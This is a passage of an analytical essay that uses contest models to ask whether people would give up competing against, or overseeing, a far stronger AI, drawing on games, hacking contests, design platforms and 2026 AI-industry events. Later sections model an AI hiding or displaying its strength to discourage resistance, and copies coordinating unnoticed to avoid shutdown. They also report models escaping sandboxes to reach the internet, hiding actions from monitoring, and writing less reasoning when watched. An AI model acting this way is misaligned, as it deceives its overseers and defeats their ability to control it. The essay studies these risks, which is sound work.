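The Go player Lee Sedol lost to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016 and later retired from professional play. ITPro's *Go champion quits because of "unbeatable" AI* reported that he told an interviewer that even if he became the top player, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". AlphaGo hadn't entered his tournaments, so it didn't lower his chance of winning one, but it made winning less valuable because the best human was no longer the best player. In a contest model this is a smaller stake, which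 reduces effort even between equals. One player's account can't show how common this reaction is.

Human hackers do have to compete against machines, because rival teams use AI. In a capture-the-flag competition, teams break into deliberately flawed software to find hidden pieces of text. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) report in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* that AI solved almost all the challenges in one of the hardest categories at the 2026 qualifiers for DiceCTF, a prominent event. They interviewed three experienced players and organisers. One, a cryptography player who competes at national-team level, said he used to feel he had a fighting chance, but now dozens of teams have solved everything by the time he starts, which he finds very demotivating. Another said senior players have told organisers they won't compete unless AI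 is banned.

This fits the raffle model with many strong contestants, in which anyone whose costs are even slightly higher stays out. A hacker who refuses to use AI is at a much greater disadvantage. But three people can only illustrate a reaction, and one of them also thought the hacking scene was already shrinking and AI had merely sped this up.

There is better data on design contests, where clients offer a cash award for the best logo. In *Threatened by AI* (2022), Mikhail Lysyakov and Siva Viswanathan studied one platform before and after it introduced an AI logo maker. Some designers who had mainly entered simple logo contests left the platform. More capable designers moved to contests for complex work, which the AI couldn't do. Successful designers submitted more entries to each contest and made them more complex and emotional, while unsuccessful ones entered more contests without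 improving their designs.

So the weaker designers were more likely to leave and the successful ones tried harder, much as Müller and Schotter found in the laboratory. However, the AI didn't enter these contests. Clients could use it instead of holding one, and Maryland Smith Research's *Design AI Poses a Threat to Human Designers’ Jobs* (2022) describes it as taking over much of the demand for simple logos. A designer might have left because there was less work to compete for, even if she thought her chances in each contest were no worse than before.

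The same uncertainty affects a study of the art site DeviantArt, which added an AI image generator in November 2022. Lin found in *Hiding From Generative AI* that digital artists who didn't use AI then published 21% fewer works, in contrast to artists who made physical crafts. But the site had also begun using artworks as training data by default, so the digital artists may have published less to protect their work, not because they were discouraged.

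### Contests that keep machines out

A person who won't compete against machines can still compete against people, if somebody keeps the machines out. Chess has worked this way for decades. According to the technology news site The Decoder, former world champion Garry Kasparov says that AI hasn't hurt chess and that people are still interested in human players. In *8 years later*, a piece on Google's own blog, Lee (2024) wrote that Go became even more popular in Korea after his defeat. Both statements are opinions by famous players, and neither player gives figures for how many people play.

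Other contests have begun to limit or exclude AI. Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests, restricted the use of AI after OpenAI's o1 model outperformed 93% of human participants in simulated contests, The Decoder reported. The logo-contest site 48hourslogo has let clients choose human-only contests since March 2026 (*New Feature*, 2026).

Rules like these are hard to enforce online. Pan et al. (2025) describe scandals over AI-assisted entries in programming contests, including national-level ones, and note that there is still little empirical work on how the people involved respond. RitzSec, an online hacking event that allowed limited AI use, banned about a hundred teams after it closed. Enforcement is easier in person, though not foolproof. Macaulay and colleagues report that the UK's national hacking team held a final on locked-down laptops that didn't even allow copying and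 pasting. One competitor in a final of this kind still reached an AI feature through a search page, and the organisers caught him by inspecting network traffic.

People also need a reason to enter a human-only division. The hacking event KalmarCTF ran a separate scoreboard for people who declared they weren't using AI, but it offered no prizes. One interviewee said a similar division at another event attracted little interest because people had nothing to gain by entering it. If all the rewards stay in the contest against machines, people who leave it may not join one against humans.

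### Using the machine

Many contestants have responded by using AI themselves. One of the hackers in the interviews still competes, but mainly to qualify for other events, and he lets AI solve many of the challenges. He had meant to learn cryptography but decided he didn't need to, because the AI could do it all. An outside observer would see him scoring well, but not that he makes less effort than he used to. At one European event in October 2025, at least one team reportedly spent about $8,000 on AI models, replacing hours of work with money.

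Participation is a poor measure of human effort when people can use AI to produce entries. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Everyone Can Submit*, show that competition on the data-science site Kaggle and the freelancing site Freelancer increased sharply after ChatGPT appeared. They attribute this to AI making entries easier to produce, though a rise over time can't prove that. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* reports that participants on a hacking competition platform have solved challenges faster since 2023, and that more people have attempted categories in which beginners used to struggle. A discouraged person can give up on their own skill and still enter more contests than before by using AI.

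Go players have used machines to improve their own play. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) compared players' moves with those of a strong program and found little change after AlphaGo's debut. Play improved, mostly in the first 50 moves, once players could study with open-source programs and analysis tools. The comparison accounted for differences between individual players, so the improvement is unlikely to come from weak players leaving the game.

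*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that players' decisions also became more original. Decision quality rose sharply even after the researchers excluded every move that matched the program's choice, so memorising the program's moves can't explain all of the improvement. Neither study measured effort, but discouraged players would be unlikely to improve this much. The players were still competing against other people, who had access to the same programs.

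Access to AI can also make people give up sooner. One interviewee helped run a hacking event for younger entrants, where the organisers supplied an AI model that could explain concepts but not solve the challenges. Many teams tried to get the answers from it, failed, and then gave up instead of attempting the challenges themselves.

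## Whether humans would stop contesting a far stronger AI

The machines in those studies beat people at games, puzzles and design, but none was trying to take control. In a takeover, the prize would be lasting control over human affairs, and the AI might be further ahead than any opponent in the experiments or wars described so far. Whether people would give up depends partly on what giving up would involve.

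### Three ways to stop contesting

People might refuse to fight an open conflict. If AI systems had seized weapons factories and data centres, for example, governments might surrender instead of bombing those sites. Such a surrender would most closely match dropout in the contest models and Denmark's choice in 1940.

People might also spend less on oversight while it still works. Oversight means testing AI systems, watching what they do and keeping the ability to switch them off. Engineers might cut back on it if they decided that any system clever enough to be dangerous would evade their monitoring anyway. The gap between humans and AI may still be small then, and no conflict would have started, so oversight is more like the first battle in a long series than a single contest.

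People might also hand over decisions without a fight, even if they don't feel outmatched, because an AI makes them better or more cheaply, or because competitors who have already done so are pulling ahead. In *AI #196* (late November 2026), the blogger thezvi described a debate about "Handoverism", which concerns how people could build very powerful AI without handing power to it. He suggested that if they can't avoid the handover without doing something even worse, perhaps they shouldn't build it.

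Contest models explain little about why people willingly hand over decisions, because they assume rivals who know they want the same prize, but they do show why a handover matters later. A company that lets an AI run its network security raises the AI's ability relative to its own in any future conflict over that network, much as the Finnish islands would have helped the Soviet Union in a later war with Finland.

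The explainer site AISafety.info suggests that a weak AI might obey people, an AI about as powerful as people might trade with them, and a far more capable one might try to seize control. If so, people will make their most useful decisions about oversight before AI is far enough ahead that it might discourage them.

### Ability ratios of 10 and 100

The table shows how much effort humans would spend, and how often they would win, if they behaved as the contest models assume. The AI is the favourite, and efforts are percentages of the AI's stake. Humans' stake equals the AI's in the first three rows and is ten times as large in the last two.

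| Assumption | Human effort, ratio 10 | Human odds, ratio 10 | Human effort, ratio 100 | Human odds, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery contest, both sides choose at once | 8.3% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| All-pay auction (average effort) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Lottery contest, AI commits first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lottery contest, human stakes ten times higher | 250% | 50% | 83% | 9.1% |
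| The same, but humans can spend at most 50% | 50% | 22% | 50% | 7.1% |

When both sides choose at once in a lottery contest, discouragement reduces total spending but again doesn't change the odds. At an ability ratio of 100, the two sides together spend 2% of the stake instead of 50%, and humans win 1% of the time either way. They lose because of the ability gap, and their low effort doesn't reduce their chances further.

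Humans do worse in the all-pay auction because it is more decisive, not because they drop out most of the time. If they spent the same amount every time, the AI could always spend just enough to beat them.

An AI that commits first does win because humans give up, provided they can see the commitment and know that it is final. Caring more about the result protects humans only up to a point. In a lottery contest, the AI can shut them out whenever the ratio of its ability to theirs is at least twice the ratio of their stake to its own. If humans value winning ten times as much as the AI does, an AI ten times as able can't shut them out, and the odds stay even. An AI a hundred times as able can shut them out by committing a tenth of its stake.

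Discouragement after an early loss can also lead to defeat. Suppose humans face an AI ten times as able in a best-of-three series of lottery battles. Humans would win the series 2.3% of the time if both sides spent equally throughout. In equilibrium they win about 0.15% of the time, and they spend only about 0.01% of the stake on the first battle because their prospects in the rest of the series are so poor. If humans had ten times as much at stake as the AI, the series would start out even, but after losing the first battle they would win the series only one time in eight, as in the earlier series between equals.

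Discouragement matters most in the oversight of AI, because a lapse there could be the early loss that makes later resistance look pointless. The models may overestimate how readily people give up, though. In laboratory contests, people who lost the first battle did not cut their spending in the second, but their opponents were no stronger than they were.

### Whether an AI would show its strength

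An AI might influence how hard people fight by influencing what they believe about it. Suppose it really is a hundred times as able as they are, both sides value winning equally, and they choose at the same time in a lottery contest. Humans spend what would be right if their belief about the AI were true, and the AI knows this and responds as well as it can:

| What humans believe | Human effort | AI effort | Human odds |
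|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is 100 times less able than they are | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| The AI is 10 times less able | 8.3% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| The two sides are equal | 25% | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| The AI is 10 times more able | 8.3% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| The AI is 100 times more able (the truth) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The AI does worst if people think they are evenly matched with it, and equally well if they think it is harmless or overwhelming. People who feel safe spend as little as people who feel hopeless, so low spending on oversight wouldn't show which they felt.

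The more people value winning, the more reason an AI has to hide its strength. If people value winning ten times as much as the AI does and know how able it is, they spend 83% of what winning is worth to the AI and win 9.1% of the time. If they think they are a hundred times as able as the AI, they spend only 1% and win 1% of the time. To discourage them that much by displaying its strength, the AI would have to seem about 10,000 times as able as they are. So an AI gains by displaying its strength if that would make people quit, and by hiding it if they would fight anyway.

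Human determination also affects whether the AI starts a conflict. After subtracting its own effort, an AI a hundred times as able can expect 98% of its stake from fighting people who value winning as much as it does, or 99% if it can commit first. Against people who value winning ten times as much as it does, it can expect 83%, or 90% if it commits first. An AI that could get 95% of what it wants by cooperating would therefore be better off attacking the first group but cooperating with the second. People could prevent a takeover by being willing to fight, even if they would almost certainly lose.

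A favourite that expects little resistance also prepares less. At a ratio of 100 and with equal stakes, the AI spends 1% of the stake when it expects humans to spend 1%. If humans instead spend 25% while the AI still spends 1%, they win 20% of the time. If the AI had expected this, it would have spent 4.8%, and humans would have won 5% of the time. Humans would gain by looking discouraged while secretly preparing, but a whole population would find that hard to do, particularly against an AI that could read much of people's communication.

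History offers a few examples of states showing or hiding their strength. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev's boast in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, which was meant to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The United States built missiles faster instead, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the bluff failed because the Soviets never backed it up. When the Soviets demonstrated a real but narrow lead by launching Sputnik, the United States sped up and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, and each has other explanations.

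Firms face the same choice when deciding whether to publish their progress. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, a 2016 model of research races, mentions earlier work in which firms disclose results to signal strength or to drive out rivals who dislike risk.

Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that bluffing might work better for an AI than for a state, because people find AI abilities unusually hard to measure. Bluffing could also work better for people if an AI were equally unsure of their abilities.

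### Whether people would notice and resist

An AI no cleverer than people could still have a large advantage through numbers. Training a human-level system might take so much computing power that its developer could then use the same hardware to run hundreds of millions of copies. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware, recruit human allies and wait until they controlled enough property that nobody could switch them all off. Their revolt might look like many human revolutions, with scattered incidents followed by a sudden rising. The argument assumes that the copies share a goal that conflicts with people's goals and can coordinate unnoticed.

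People might switch to fighting just as suddenly once they saw the threat. Civil wars usually involve many competing interests, but an AI takeover would harm nearly everyone, so people would have good reason to unite against it. The contest model would represent this as a very large human stake.

But humanity isn't one decision-maker. Suppose humans' tenfold stake is the sum of ten countries' stakes, each as large as the AI's, and a human victory would save all ten, whichever of them contributed. Each country stops adding effort when one more unit is no longer worthwhile for that country alone. Together they exert only as much effort as one country would, worth 8.3% of the AI's stake at a ratio of 10, and they win 9.1% of the time instead of the 50% they would if they acted as one. An enforceable agreement to share the effort would solve this, but countries would have to reach it in time.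 Some people might also side with the AI, and surrender could spread between countries as it does between army units.

Others expect that people would never get a chance to decide to resist. *more thoughts on the human agi war* summarizes this view, in which an AI makes slow, hidden moves that never raise a collective alarm, people fail to unite, and the AI then wins easily. If that is right, discouragement hardly matters, because nobody consciously quits. The post accepts this view but adds that people can make many moves before any such AI can respond.

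Those moves help most if they reduce the AI's ability ratio. Suppose people value winning ten times as much as the AI does, and early restrictions on its access to weapons and computing power cut its ratio from 100 to 50. People's chance of winning rises from 9% to 17%, and their expected gain, after subtracting their own effort, rises by about a fifth of the value the AI places on winning. If they cared only about averages, that increase is the most they would give up to get the restrictions.

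Some people doubt that the conflict would be worth fighting. *What Would Power Seeking Misaligned AGI Actually Do* argues that a very capable AI would have many mutually beneficial arrangements to consider before choosing hostility, but concedes that some of these might resemble domestication, with the AI in effect farming people. Others expect people to accept a gradual loss of control because even imperfect AI brings large benefits, and think that keeping control forever isn't worth the long struggle.

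In a contest model, these beliefs lower the human stake. If people value winning only a tenth as much as the AI does, an AI ten times as able beats them 99% of the time, as often as an AI a hundred times as able would if the stakes were equal. Lowering the human stake that much by persuading people that defeat would be tolerable would therefore help an AI as much as a tenfold increase in its ability. Whether defeat would be tolerable depends on what the AI wants, which can't be learned from contest theory.

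### When the gap is extreme or unknown

Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He thinks strategic models stop applying when one side is dramatically stronger, as when people step on ant-hills, because the stronger side's costs shrink towards nothing.

The lottery formula can still be calculated for such gaps, but the result supports his point. At a ratio of 1,000, the AI spends 0.1% of the stake and wins 99.9% of the time. A peaceful deal would save the two sides together only 0.2% of the stake, so the AI would have almost no reason to bargain, and it would hardly matter whether humans fought or gave up. The comparison with ants fits less well before such a gap opens, because people currently run the data centres that AI depends on, whereas ants have no such control over people.

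Within the range he does cover, Goldstein thinks war between humans and AI is relatively likely, partly because humans may be overconfident rather than discouraged. Many people doubt that AI could be a real opponent, so those in charge may put their chance of winning at 100%. The two sides could also disagree about the odds because they analyse information differently and have no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from.

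He also expects power shifts. If AI keeps improving, people may want to fight while they still can. Suppose they have a 60% chance of winning now and almost none later, and they value each period at 90% of the one before. Holding the whole stake forever is then worth ten periods of holding it, so fighting now is worth six, minus their losses in the war. By waiting, they could keep at most the whole stake for this one period. They would gain by fighting if their losses were less than about five periods' worth of the stake. Once their chance of winning is below 10%, no further decline gives them a reason to fight. An expected gap can therefore make people more aggressive at first and more submissive later.

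A deal might not remove the incentive, since many of the things people and AI would bargain over are themselves sources of power. Goldstein's examples are an off-switch and an AI's right to improve itself. He suggests capping growth in AI capabilities and measuring them better, which would make both the odds and any bargain more stable.

Uncertainty about the AI's ability can also keep people in the contest. Suppose they think the AI is equally likely to be their equal or a hundred times as able, and the AI knows which is true. In a simultaneous lottery contest with equal stakes, they spend 13% of the stake, compared with 1% if they were sure it was a hundred times as able. They spend more because they might be facing an AI they could beat. If it turns out to be the stronger one, they win 3.7% of the time instead of 1%.

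Nobody knows what an AI's costs and stakes would be either. The lottery contest assumes the AI gives up something it values when it makes an effort. If it had no other use for its resources, it would commit all of them, like the commander in the classic Blotto game. Its stake might be close to zero if it cared only about the tasks people gave it, or far larger than people's stake if its plans depended on control.

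The AI side might be divided, as the human side would be. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with a wide range of designs to make it harder for them to coordinate. Systems that stayed loyal to people would also narrow the gap in strength, since people could use them to defend themselves.

No evidence covers a gap as large as the one between humans and a far stronger AI. The laboratory contests described earlier tested gaps of at most fourfold, and Ferraz and Houf's optimising machine was about as good as the people bidding against it. Wars involve larger gaps in resources, but the armies are made up of people who think in much the same way and can usually negotiate a surrender.

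### Races between developers

For now, the contestants who might be discouraged are mostly AI developers competing with each other. Their discouragement could help people keep control of AI, because a developer that isn't trying to overtake a rival can spend more on safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race between two states to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a fixed research capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, and every unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit. The better-performing state is more likely to win, and the winner then causes a disaster for everyone with a probability equal to the safety it gave up. The more hostile the two states are, the less the loser gets from its rival's success.

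When both know each other's capabilities and the better performer always wins, the formula is simple. Let $\Delta$ be the gap in capability and $\eta$ the level of enmity, from just above 0 to 1. The leader's safety is

$$\min\left(1,\frac{\Delta}{\eta}\right)$$

and the laggard's is $1-\eta$ times as much. With enmity of 0.9, the risk of disaster is 90% if the gap is 0.09, 50% if it is 0.45, and zero if it is 0.9 or more.

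Learning the size of the gap makes the race much safer if the gap is large and much more dangerous if it is small. On average, openness about capabilities is worse than secrecy only when the race is very decisive. In one of the paper's illustrations, this happens once a lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time.

In the limiting case above, the risk falls because the leader is far enough ahead to be careful, not because the laggard is discouraged. With enmity of 0.9, the laggard's safety never exceeds 0.1, however far behind it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite a related model in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. That model's published summary, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, adds that a laggard with little capability holds back from using the risky technology unless it catches up.

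People who fall behind in an experimental race don't seem to give up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but carried a growing risk of a setback. Among the 338 people in the analysis, those behind chose unsafe development more often than those ahead. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each extra step a player was ahead cut their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter.

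That estimate is barely statistically significant, and the effect disappears for players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves. The data supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, about the level of risk and people's attitudes to it. The gaps were also small, because a lead could grow by at most half a step per round.

Developers may keep racing even if they would all prefer to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) presents a model in which, when the risk of disaster is high compared with profits, each developer wants to stop if and only if its rivals do. If developers can't reliably see whether the others have stopped, the race turns into a war of attrition, in which each tries to outlast the others.

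A laggard may also keep competing because the leader's work helps it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in late 2026, estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans' lead. It compares them to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, the earlier example of empowerment. By this reasoning, if American developers slowed down, Chinese ones would lose some of that help, and the lead would shrink less than many people expect.

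### How people responded in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI could soon speed up AI research beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research. These employees expect to face something they might not be able to control, and they responded by seeking more oversight. But signing a letter takes little effort, and employees who thought resistance was hopeless would have had no reason to sign.

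According to the letter, competitive pressure, not hopelessness, keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, makes the same point and reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. If she is right, people spend too little on controlling AI mainly because they are competing with each other.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company barred internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October.

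This is some evidence against discouragement, since OpenAI put more effort into oversight after a failure. But the pause lasted less than a month, and the company had commercial reasons to prevent another incident. It had already told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Reuters also reports that earlier in the year two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

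Since then access has widened again. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported in early December that OpenAI would offer its most capable models, the Astra line, to more developers and businesses, with stronger safeguards on their use. Slowing the whole industry was still only a proposal. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published a second essay on pacing that included five elements he thinks any effective law should contain. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence and that even its best practices fall far short of what is needed.

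The clearest sign of discouragement would be people who stop checking AI systems because they think the checks no longer work. Rodriguez describes how that could happen. Testers found that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. She attributes decisions like this to competition, since every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers.
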